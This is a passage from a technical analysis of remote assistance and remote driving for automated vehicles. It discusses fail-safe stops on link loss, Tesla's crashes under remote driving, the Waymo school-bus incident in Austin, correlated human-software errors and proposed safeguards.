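| 6.5 m/s², emergency braking | 4 m | 19 m |
| 3.41 m/s², firm braking | 6 m | 32 m |
| 1.71 m/s², gentle braking | 11 m | 61 m |

Gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to react, but at 50 km/h the operator then has to keep 61 m of road clear, which may be impossible between barriers and parked machinery. A shorter corridor is easier to keep clear but requires hard braking. The free corridor therefore protects people in front of the car but does not solve the risk of a rear-end collision.

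It also shows only what is free now. A car braking firmly from 50 km/h takes more than four seconds to stop, and in that time a worker walking at 1.5 m/s covers over 6 m. From 20 km/h, the car stops in about two seconds and the worker covers less than 3 m.

Later methods build the stop into the operator's commands. In *Safe Corridor* (2022), the operator implicitly plans a safe trajectory while driving, and the car follows it to a safe state if the link no longer meets the requirements. Majstorović and colleagues describe a simpler method in which the operator sends the path in segments of several metres. The car stops at the end of the last segment unless another has arrived, so a lost link has the same effect as an operator who takes too long.

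In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), the car follows the operator's path while recalculating a stopping manoeuvre at every time step, with an updated path and speed. If the network fails completely, the car carries out the latest manoeuvre, which can account for changes since the operator's last command, provided that the car can detect them.

### Slowing down and avoiding weak coverage

Lower speed shortens the corridor, gives people less time to walk into it and reduces the force of a collision. Brettin and colleagues (2026) describe a method by Neumeier and Facchi that reduces a remotely driven car's speed according to network performance, the distance to the vehicle ahead and road curvature. It also plans routes only over roads where the network is good enough.

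Vay has developed a related procedure for adding a district to its service. The company first checks the speed limits, predicts how often the connection will fail, and tests the connection, the vehicle and the operators. After adding the district, it monitors conditions and withdraws permission if they change.

These measures make connection losses rarer and can make their consequences less severe. But even on a road with excellent average coverage, the car can lose its connection for three seconds when many people use the network at once, and it then needs a response that does not depend on the network.

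### Allowing remote operation only where the car can stop

Brettin and colleagues (2026) therefore allow remote operation only where the car can still stop if the connection is lost. The manufacturer first specifies a system that can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link, either the ADS itself or a dedicated system such as Safe Halt. The manufacturer then establishes the conditions in which that system works, and these become the boundary of a "teleoperation ODD". An operator may guide the car beyond the ADS's own ODD, but only within this boundary.

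In the construction site, the car may accept remote guidance if the on-board system can stop it safely there. If not, it has to stop before the site or avoid it. The proposal distinguishes four states, which Brettin and colleagues classify with the terms of Stolte and colleagues:

| State | What follows a fault or a lost link | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS drives inside its ODD | The vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre | Fail-safe |
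| An operator drives or advises inside the teleoperation ODD | The on-board system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre | Fail-degraded or fail-safe |
| The ADS drives outside its ODD without detecting this | Undefined | Fail-unsafe |
| An operator drives or advises outside the teleoperation ODD | Undefined | Fail-unsafe |

As the car approaches the edge of the ADS's ODD, the ADS can hand over to an operator or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre while the car is still inside. At the edge of the teleoperation ODD, the operator can hand back to the ADS if the car is re-entering the ADS's ODD. Otherwise, the car has to stop while it still can. Both schemes depend on detecting the edge, which is difficult in practice when the limit is a number, such as a delay of 250 ms, and the actual value hovers around it.

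An operator could also cross the boundary deliberately. Brettin and colleagues advise against this but allow exceptions in emergencies, such as a passenger in immediate danger or a rescue during a natural disaster.

The proposal's example is a highway in Berlin with a limit of 80 km/h. The ADS drives in sunshine, an operator takes over in rain, and neither may drive in snow. The authorities could then permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter. This scheme requires a lot of the on-board system. Stopping from 80 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 7.4 seconds and 82 m, so the system has to detect obstacles at that distance in rain too heavy for the ADS to drive in.

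Remote operation can therefore extend the ODD only to conditions in which the car can at least stop on its own, and the conditions that the ADS excludes are usually the difficult ones. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the stopping system is itself a Level 4 system, since no human is available to take over from it. Companies often adopt remote operation to avoid the difficulties of Level 4, but this proposal brings some of them back. Hans, one of the paper's authors, works for Vay, a remote-driving company.

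### Whether the link needs an ASIL

A German expert group coordinated by the Federal Highway Research Institute left the safety rating of the link open in *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"* (Baumann, Bengler and colleagues, 2023). The group asked whether remote operation needs an ASIL or only ordinary quality management, and whether a radio link could meet an ASIL's requirements at all. For remote driving with an ASIL, it asked how much warning a remote person would need to react in time as a fallback. It also asked whether emergency braking is a sufficient response to a lost link, especially on motorways. Brettin, Salem and Maurer, three of the four people behind the 2026 proposal, belonged to the group.

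The teleoperation ODD partly addresses these questions. If the car can always stop safely without the link, losing the link is no longer dangerous in itself. The strict requirements then apply to the on-board stopping system, and the link needs only ordinary quality management. This resembles the split between D(D) and QM(D) in the worked example.

The argument holds for a link that goes silent, but a link can also deliver old video or late commands. A steering command that arrives half a second late can be more dangerous than none. The car therefore has to check the age and origin of every message, and the equipment that does this becomes part of the safety case. May Mobility says that its system blocks expired or unauthorised commands. Zoox says that its robotaxis will not act on advice based on stale video if the advice conflicts with what the car detects.

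How often the link fails still matters, because every lost link causes a stop, and each stop carries some risk from the traffic behind. A link that fails ten times as often produces ten times as many stops, whatever its formal rating. The modem and the stopping system also need a dependent failure analysis.

### Stopping where the car cannot drive on

The dilemma assumes that an ADS outside its ODD cannot be relied on to stop. That may be too strict, since stopping in a construction site requires much less than driving through it. To stop, the car has to follow its current path for a few seconds and avoid any obstacles, without working out which lane is open, whether a worker's gesture applies to it or how to merge at the end.

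The shorter duration greatly reduces the risk. Suppose an ADS would make a dangerous mistake once every 10 hours while driving through construction sites, which is far too often to let it drive there. If it only has to brake for five seconds when the link fails, and the link fails once every 1,000 hours of remote guidance, it would make a dangerous mistake during a stop about once every 7 million hours.

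This calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over time, which may not be true. The car requested help from the operator because it could not handle something in the scene. If it mistakes an open trench for a shadow, it will probably still do so while it is stopping.

The type of remote help also matters, although Brettin and colleagues apply their proposal to both remote driving and remote assistance. Under waypoint guidance, the car's own perception and planning are already running when the link fails and only have to continue until the car stops. Under direct control, they may not be running. When the operator supplies complete trajectories, the car may do no more than follow them.

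A manufacturer could also combine the methods. The car would follow the operator's latest path and use an independent set of sensors to adjust its speed if anyone steps in front of it. Safe Halt already works this way, except that its emergency path comes from the normal driving software.

### What the companies say their cars do

Five of the companies that wrote to Senator Markey say their vehicles can reach safety without remote help. Aurora says its trucks can pull off the freeway, and Motional says its cars can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which it describes as a precaution that also helps it keep track of its fleet. Nuro has several backup connections, and its vehicles come to "a safe state" if all of them fail. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Zoox's can operate fully without a connection, including during an automated pull-over.

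If these statements hold wherever the cars accept help, the companies already meet the central condition that Brettin and colleagues set, with the ADS as the stopping system. Motional adds that its remote sessions usually take place while the car is stationary or moving very slowly, which makes stopping easier.

The evidence is thin, however. The senator asked the companies for their internal rules on failed or degraded connections. Waymo and May Mobility withheld theirs as confidential, and Nuro declined to give specifics about its technology and operations. Aurora confirmed it has plans for network disruptions but did not describe them. Tesla does not explain what its cars do if the connection fails while an operator is driving.

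Waymo has had the most outside scrutiny. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025 and spent several days at one of its centres. The audit covered training and daily work, and confirmed that Waymo follows the industry's recommended practice. Waymo also says it tests whether the ADS refuses unsafe paths in every software release. As Waymo describes them, neither the audit nor the tests show where a car stops if the link fails halfway through a construction site.

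Waymo's cars also pull over after a collision, even if no remote human has confirmed that one happened. They can therefore respond without a connection, but the car can move before anyone has looked, as Cruise's did in San Francisco. A company that wanted a person to look first would need the car to stay still while the connection is down, even if it blocks a lane.

Brettin and colleagues (2026) find it unclear how the companies' systems work in such situations, since the ADS usually seems to remain active while it asks for help in a scene it may not have been designed for. They do not claim that the cars are unable to stop. Under their proposal, each company would have to state the conditions in which its car can stop unaided and allow remote operation only in those conditions. British guidance already calls for an on-board ability to stop when the link fails. German rules require a minimal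 risk manoeuvre for remotely driven cars but do not specify it in detail.

The companies could test their claim with recordings they already have. A car driving through a 200 m construction site at 20 km/h takes 36 seconds. Engineers could replay the drive in simulation and cut the link at every tenth of a second, which would give 360 stops. For each stop, they could check whether the car hit anything, how much room the driver behind had, and whether an ambulance could still get past.

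## Tesla's crashes under remote driving

A remote driver can hit something even when the connection works. Of the seven developers that wrote to Senator Markey, only Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car. By November 2026, Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, including five that happened while remote staff were driving. These counts come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that uses NHTSA's crash data.

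NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* says that for most of a year Tesla was the only operator to withhold every crash description as confidential business information. Tesla released them in May 2026.

### A fence, a barricade and a tree stump

In July 2025, shortly after Tesla's service opened in Austin, a robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street and did not drive on. The safety monitor in the car asked the remote team for help. A remote operator took control, gradually sped up and turned left, according to Tesla's description in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The car crossed to the left side of the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. There were no passengers. The monitor had minor injuries but did not go to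 hospital, according to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*.

In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The operator took over once the ADS had stopped, drove straight on and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. Nobody was hurt. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which reproduces the federal record, gives the time as 03:44, so it was presumably dark. Tesla coded the car's movement as leaving its lane or the road, but described the car as going straight. Both could be true if the lane shifted at the construction site.

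In May 2026, a robotaxi without passengers stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. A remote operator was helping it get out when it entered a grassy slope. As the operator continued the recovery, the car hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla calls the stump "hidden" in the record that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, this was the first report in which Tesla listed a remote operator in the driver field, where it had entered "None" for the January crash.

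Tesla's wording for Houston is vaguer than for Austin. Tesla wrote that the ADS "was being supported remotely", which could mean either remote driving or a series of short commands. The entry in the driver field makes remote driving more likely, and both Electrek and Motorhead interpret it that way.

Motorhead's count includes two more crashes, both coded as having a remote operator. In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla gave no reason for the takeover in the fifth.

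### The limits Tesla described

In its letter to the senator dated 26 March 2026, two months after the barricade crash, Tesla described direct control as a last resort, used after all other ways of intervening have failed. Operators can first change the destination or a waypoint, reboot systems, or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

If none of this works, an operator can request direct control. The ADS has to grant the request, and the car must be moving at no more than 2 mph, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says that direct control starts only from a standstill. Before accepting commands, the software checks the connection quality and the health of the vehicle's systems. It then caps the speed at 10 mph and limits acceleration.

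Tesla did not say when it introduced these limits. It also did not answer the senator's questions about crashes involving remote staff, the number of remote sessions and the delay on the link. If the limits already applied in Austin, both operators crashed while keeping to the maximum speed. An operator can meet every condition Tesla listed and still drive into a fence, because none of them concerns what is in the car's path. Even when a good connection provides a clear picture, the operator has to notice a barricade and judge its distance, which is harder without the sensations of sitting in the car.

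The speed ceiling makes crashes less severe. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 25 mph it has nearly eight times as much as at 9 mph. But the monitor was injured, so a manufacturer could not simply rate such crashes S0, the ISO 26262 class for no injuries. A pedestrian standing where the fence stood would have had no seat belt or bodywork for protection.

A lower speed limit would also give the operator more room to correct a mistake. Suppose an operator needs one second to react to an obstacle, signal delays total 0.3 seconds and the car brakes at 3 m/s².

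| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m |
| 9 mph | 5.2 m | 2.7 m | 7.9 m |

At 9 mph, the operator has to notice the barricade from about 8 m away. At 2 mph, 1.3 m is enough, but the shorter distance doesn't help if the operator never sees the obstacle, as with the stump in Houston.

### Moving a car that had already stopped

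In the earlier example, the taxi's main computer failed and the remote human came too late. The operator in Austin wasn't under that time pressure, because the ADS had already stopped the car. The operator could have studied the street for a minute before touching the controls. The danger arose when the operator set the car moving again.

Motorhead accepts that these crashes do not disqualify Tesla from SAE Level 4. That level requires the ADS to reach a safe stop without human help, and these cars had stopped. It does not require the ADS to resume driving afterwards.

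It is unclear how urgently the cars needed to move. The car in July was at the side of the street, and the one in Houston was in a dead end with nobody inside. Tesla's descriptions do not cover the surrounding traffic, but neither location suggests that another vehicle was about to hit the car. Waiting for somebody to collect the car would probably have taken longer but been no less safe.

Tesla justifies remote driving as a way to move a car promptly out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee. But in both Austin crashes, a monitor was already in the car, a Model Y with a steering wheel and pedals, and could in principle have driven it away. Tesla does not explain why a remote operator drove instead. It may have wanted to practise the procedure it would need without monitors, whom it began removing on 22 January 2026.

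It is also unclear what the monitors could do once the operator had taken over. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitors were behind the wheel in both crashes, while eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that most of Tesla's monitors sat in the front passenger seat. TechSpot describes a kill switch that let monitors override the system. Tesla's descriptions of the two crashes do not mention anyone using it.

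The monitors had little time to react. At a gentle 1 m/s², a car reaches 8 mph from a standstill in 3.6 seconds and 6.4 m. Someone who has just asked a remote colleague for help will probably assume at first that the colleague has a plan, and may not object to a left turn until the kerb is close. But two crashes do not show that monitors are poor at this task, because crash reports leave out the cases where a monitor stopped the car in time.

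### Whether the car could have refused

Tesla reported all five crashes with the ADS "verified engaged", but this may not mean that the software was still driving or even watching the road. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA analysis, counts crashes in which the ADS was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash qualifies even if a human took control 20 seconds before impact.

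The reports therefore do not establish whether the car's obstacle detection was on when it reached the fence. It may have been off, or on but unable to recognise the fence. It may also have detected the fence but not been permitted to brake. Each possibility would call for a different remedy, and Tesla has not said which applies. Tesla's letter does not mention a check for obstacles, but it introduces its safety checks with "such as", so the list may be incomplete.

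Automatic braking would have needed only a short detection range. A car travelling at 9 mph that reacts in 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² stops within 4 m, half the distance the remote operator would have needed.

One reason not to give the ADS a complete veto is that a car may be stuck because its software has mistaken something harmless for an obstacle. If the software could block every movement towards that object, the remote driver could never free the car. A designer could let the remote driver tell the software to ignore a single object, as in perception modification, while the car continues to brake for everything else. The software could also prevent the car from climbing a kerb unless the remote driver confirms it separately. Such a rule might have stopped the car in the July crash before it reached the fence.

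Even an active check might have missed an obstacle. Electrek lists several objects that Tesla's ADS hit without a remote driver, including a metal chain across a car park entrance at 6 mph, a protruding trailer hitch at 18 mph and, in reverse, a wooden electricity pole at 1 mph. In May 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove into another chain. A construction barricade is larger than a chain and should be easier to detect, but these collisions give little reason to assume that the software would catch an operator's mistakes.

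In Houston, the operator and the ADS probably had the same blind spot. If grass hid the stump from the cameras, neither could detect it, and handing control from one to the other could not reveal it, though a person walking around the car might have found it.

### Five crashes in an unknown number of sessions

Companies file crash reports only after a crash, so every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes. Calculating the operators' error rate also requires the number of times they drove a car without hitting anything. Tesla should have this number because it logs all remote actions, but it has not published it.

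| If operators had driven this many times | Five crashes would mean |
|---|---|
| 100 | One crash in 20 sessions |
| 1,000 | One in 200 |
| 10,000 | One in 2,000 |
| 100,000 | One in 20,000 |

Even if Tesla published the number of sessions, five crashes would be too few for a precise rate. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval would run from about a third of the observed rate to more than twice it. For the three crashes in Austin and Houston alone, it would run from about a fifth to nearly three times the observed rate.

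The number of crashes is uncertain too. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an inquiry because Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Many operator errors would never appear in the data. If the operator in July had mounted the kerb but stopped short of the fence, Tesla might have had no crash to report. Hans and Adamy could calculate an error rate for Vay's trainees because they knew the distance driven and had a safety driver in the car who interrupted mistakes before they became crashes.

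Remote operators were driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, or about 12%. They almost certainly drove less than 12% of the distance, because remote driving is a last resort and is limited to 10 mph. By this rough comparison, they had more crashes per mile than the ADS.

Remote operators drive the few metres that the ADS could not manage, while many of the other crashes happened because someone drove into a stationary Tesla. This therefore does not show that people drive worse than the software in the same situation. A fairer comparison would be with similar stuck cars left in place until an employee arrived.

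### Waymo's tool for a stopped car

Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road is much more limited than Tesla's direct control. It moves the car at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. According to Waymo's letter, the tool is only for cars in the lane next to the shoulder, and only the Event Response Team, Waymo's most experienced assistants, may use it. Nobody had used it outside training by 17 February 2026, so its performance in traffic is unknown.

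Electrek writes that the tool matches the Houston situation almost exactly, but Waymo intends it for a place where standing still is very dangerous because a car or truck could hit the stopped vehicle at motorway speed. There is much less reason to accept the risk of moving a vehicle remotely on a quiet dead-end road.

With the wheels held at a fixed angle, the car also follows a predictable arc, so the agent can check the strip of road it will cover before it moves. Tesla's operators can steer while the car is moving, so they can manoeuvre around more obstacles, but they can also steer towards a fence.

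Moving this slowly is a disadvantage on a fast road. At 2 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 20 m, and part of it may still be in the traffic lane for much of that time. At 10 mph, the same distance takes less than 5 seconds. The low speed also does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision, since the Houston crash happened at 2 mph.

Motorhead points out that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving. This is expected, because neither company allows remote driving. The absence of such reports shows that the companies have avoided this type of error. It doesn't show that their remote staff make fewer mistakes, because the ADS is still driving when an assistant gives bad advice.

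Tesla may come to depend more on remote driving. On 3 September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes as having no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. When the Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin, a police officer got in and drove the car away, which an officer could not do with a Cybercab. Unless the ADS could move the Cybercab, the ambulance would have to wait for a recovery crew or a remote driver.

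## Waymo and the Austin school bus, a wrong answer from a remote assistant

Tesla's remote drivers hit things while steering. Waymo's remote assistants do not steer, but their answers can still send a stopped car forward. On 12 January 2026, an assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released its preliminary findings in March. The NTSB is a US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall.

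### One question and a one-word answer

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. It was daylight, and the road was dry. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and remain stopped. Because the road was undivided, this applied to oncoming traffic too.

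An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo car did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

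Nobody has established why the agent answered "No". The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that its final report will probably take 12 to 24 months. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The published facts do not support either explanation. The agent may equally have looked at the wrong vehicle, misread the question or clicked the wrong button.

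The car had already stopped and was obeying the law, so it could have waited until the bus left. The remote assistant gave the wrong answer before the violation, so this case tests the assistant's accuracy, not speed.

### Passes with and without a human

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses since the previous autumn. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, one approached a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened the first federal investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

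In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes drove on after stopping for a school bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to features that keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the ADS sometimes classified a stopped car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the way. Waymo corrected the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with this behaviour.

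Waymo's explanation covers a decision by the ADS and does not mention remote staff. The human's part is documented in only one of the known passes:

| Date | Place | What happened | Did a human answer a question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Atlanta | The car stopped, then drove around the bus | None mentioned |
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations | The ADS moved to avoid blocking a vehicle | None mentioned |
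| 12 January 2026 | Austin | The car stopped, sent a question and drove on | Yes, "No" |
| 14 January 2026 | Austin | The car passed a bus on a special-needs route | Not established |
| 25 March 2026 | Austin | The car passed a bus that was loading children | Not established |

The Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026) gives a total of at least 19 incidents in Austin before the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* gives more than 20 and adds that Waymo refused the school district's request to suspend service while pupils were travelling. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

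On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software correction was adequate and what caused the later passes, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA says "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that opening the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo.

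On 12 January, the correction could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented the violation. It stops the ADS from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a school bus with its signals on. That helps only if the ADS treats the vehicle as a school bus with its signals on, which is what the car's question was about. After the remote assistant answered "No", the rule may no longer have applied. This is an inference from Waymo's description of the correction, and neither agency has confirmed it.

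Waymo should change how it asks questions and uses the answers if wrong answers from assistants caused most of the later passes, but better questions would prevent very little if wrong answers caused only one. Waymo's records of each pass could show which is true. NHTSA requested such records in its published *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, including the time of each request for remote help and video of any assistant's involvement. It also asked what criteria the ADS and the assistants use to decide that a car may proceed at a stopped school bus. The request covers incidents only up to its own date, so it excludes the January pass and any after it.

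The overall rate of violations is also in dispute. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and outperform human drivers. Koopman estimates that their record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. A comparison requires the number of encounters and violations, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car has met a stopped school bus. Violations must also be detected equally thoroughly, but cameras record them on Austin's buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

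### What the car can check before it follows advice

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote that all seven companies it questioned had claimed their ADS would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin incident casts doubt on that claim. Every company except Tesla makes the claim directly in its letter. Tesla's letter describes limits and technical checks, but no ability to judge the advice itself.

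The companies word the claim differently. Aurora, the truck developer, says its ADS would not accept an unsafe recommendation (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Motional gives the example of an object in the planned path. Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo says its ADS can refuse any guidance it judges unsafe. In its example, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it.

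This check works because it doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion. The car's sensors measure the cyclist's position and speed, and its software calculates whether the car's path will cross the cyclist's. If so, the car can reject or delay the assistant's suggestion.

The agent in Michigan answered a question about what the scene meant rather than suggesting a path, and the answer changed which rules applied. If the lane ahead was clear, a collision check would not have detected a problem with driving on. To reject the "No", the ADS would have needed to judge the lights and stop arms reliably itself, and a car that can do that has much less need for remote help.

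The ADS may still have had some evidence that the answer was wrong. Waymo says that its ADS sometimes requests help even when it could confidently proceed, so a request does not prove that the software could not interpret the scene. If the ADS had fairly high confidence that the signals were on, Waymo could have designed it to stay stopped despite the "No". The NTSB has not published the software's confidence level or how much weight it gave the answer.

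Waymo points out in its recall report that a car that wrongly passes a bus can still brake for a child it detects. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the car's speed and on when the child comes into view, whereas staying behind the stop arm protects the child at any speed. On East Oltorf Street, a westbound lane and a turning lane appear to separate the bus from the lane the Waymo car was in. If each is 3.3 m wide, a child running at 3 m/s from behind the bus crosses both in 2.2 seconds. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 1.8 seconds from 20 mph, but needs 2.9 seconds from the speed limit of 35 mph.

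### Why the human and the car can make the same mistake

ISO 26262 requires a search for shared causes of failure between redundant computers. The same search is useful here, even though no part is known to have broken. The remote assistant and the ADS are separate, but they depend on the same car in at least three ways.

The first is the shared camera picture. Glare, rain on a lens or a truck in front of the stop arm can spoil it for both. A single image may also show a flashing light during the dark part of its cycle, so someone who glances at one frame could conclude that the lights are off. An assistant who watches several seconds of video would avoid this mistake, and so would software that compares successive images.

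Zoox's assistants also see the ADS's planned actions. This helps them understand why a car has stopped, but an assistant who sees that the software plans to drive on may look less carefully for a reason to wait.

Other traffic can also mislead both people and software. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the agent in Michigan answered. A person who sees several drivers pass a bus might reasonably suspect that its signals are off, and software that predicts the behaviour of other road users might make the same inference. The Star reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car's query, but the NTSB gives the sequence of events without saying that one caused the other.

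Finally, the ADS determines when a request is sent and what it asks about. It sends no request when it has high confidence in a wrong interpretation. When it does send one, the scene is more likely than usual to be hard to interpret, so an assistant's accuracy on ordinary scenes is a poor guide to their accuracy on requests. A narrow question also directs the assistant's attention, so someone asked about the signals on one vehicle may not notice a child standing beside another.

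### How much shared errors matter

The figures below are invented to illustrate the effect and do not describe Waymo. In 10,000 encounters with school buses whose signals are on, the ADS misses the signals 1% of the time, and an assistant who looks at every scene misses them 2% of the time.

| Result | If the errors are independent | If the errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both recognise the signals | 9,702 | 9,730 |
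| Only the ADS misses them | 98 | 70 |
| Only the assistant misses them | 198 | 170 |
| Both miss them | 2 | 30 |

Suppose the ADS misses the bus's signals in 1% of encounters and the assistant misses them in 2%. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the signals is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 encounters in 10,000. If the errors are correlated, perhaps because the picture is poor, the assistant might miss the signals in 30% of the scenes where the ADS does. The chance that both miss them is then 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 30 in 10,000.

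Joint errors are 15 times as common in the second case, although the ADS is still right 99% of the time and the assistant 98%. A weak correlation between their errors is enough to cause this increase, since the coefficient in this example is only about 0.2. A company that tested the ADS and the assistant separately would get the same results in both cases. To detect the difference, it would have to test assistants on the scenes that its software is more likely to get wrong.

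The outcome also depends on who can release the car. If the car moves only when both the ADS and the assistant detect no active signals, it passes 2 or 30 buses. If the assistant's "No" alone is enough, the car passes all 200 buses that the assistant misses, twice as many as the ADS would pass without help.

Waymo's cars do not request help with every bus, so a more realistic version has the ADS request it only for the 100 scenes it cannot interpret. With correlated errors, the assistant wrongly releases the car in 30 of them. That is a large improvement if the car would otherwise have driven past all 100 buses. But if the car was already stopped, as it was in Austin, and would otherwise have stayed there, the requests cause 30 violations.

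Correlation also makes it harder for the ADS to judge when to distrust an answer. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are on at 60%. Its designers assume that assistants say "No" to 2% of active buses and 98% of inactive ones. By Bayes' rule, a "No" reduces the chance that the signals are on to

0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3%.

If assistants actually answer "No" for 30% of active buses in scenes this difficult, the chance that the bus is active after a "No" is still about 31%. The ADS would be following its calculation correctly when it drove on, but the calculation would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

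### Asking a second agent

Waymo could send school-bus questions to two assistants and release the car only if both say "No". In the 100 difficult scenes, the first assistant makes 30 mistakes. If the second makes mistakes independently at the same rate, both are wrong in 9 scenes. If the second repeats half of the first assistant's mistakes because both see the same picture and question, both are wrong in 15. The second opinion would then halve the number of violations, rather than cut it by 70% as it would if the mistakes were independent.

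A second assistant would add little work. If Waymo's cars met 5,000 school buses a week and the second assistant spent ten seconds on each, that would take about 14 of the nearly 12,000 hours a week that Waymo staffs with 70 assistants on duty around the clock. If both assistants received the question at once, the car would wait only for the slower answer. Asking them one after the other would roughly double the wait, but the second could then see a more recent picture.

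### Making "No" weaker than "Yes"

If an assistant wrongly says that the signals are on, the car waits for no reason, but if the assistant wrongly says that they are off, the car may drive past children who are crossing the road. An asymmetric rule would account for this by letting a single "Yes" hold the car but never letting a single "No" release it.

To move, the car would also need its own evidence, such as having detected the stop arms folding in or the bus driving away. In Austin, this rule would have kept the car in place as long as it could not confirm that the arms were in. The rule would also protect against a mistaken click, which could still happen with better training or a faster connection.

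The rule would make some cars wait unnecessarily. If it held cars for an extra minute 200 times a week, the fleet would lose a little over three hours a week, which is very little for 3,000 cars. Individual delays could be much worse, since a broken-down bus whose lights stay on could hold a car indefinitely. A stopped car could also block an ambulance. Waymo would therefore need a separate procedure for emergencies and a time limit after which a more experienced agent reviews the scene. Reaching the limit should not release the car automatically.

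### Asking what the agent sees

The question in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle or a school bus with its signals off. An agent who could not see the signals might also have chosen "No" if the screen offered no better answer. The NTSB has not said which options the agent had.

With more open questions, an assistant would report observations. The assistant could identify the type of vehicle, then say whether the stop arms are out, folded in or hidden, and whether the red lights flash during several seconds of video. The assistant could also answer "cannot tell", and the car would stay where it is.

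Separate answers would also let the ADS check the assistant's observations against its own. If the assistant says that the vehicle is not a school bus but the ADS has clearly recognised one, the disagreement is a reason to wait and ask someone else. A single "No" doesn't show which part of the ADS's interpretation the assistant disputes. Free text would allow even more detail, but software could misinterpret it, so a short list of observations is probably safer.

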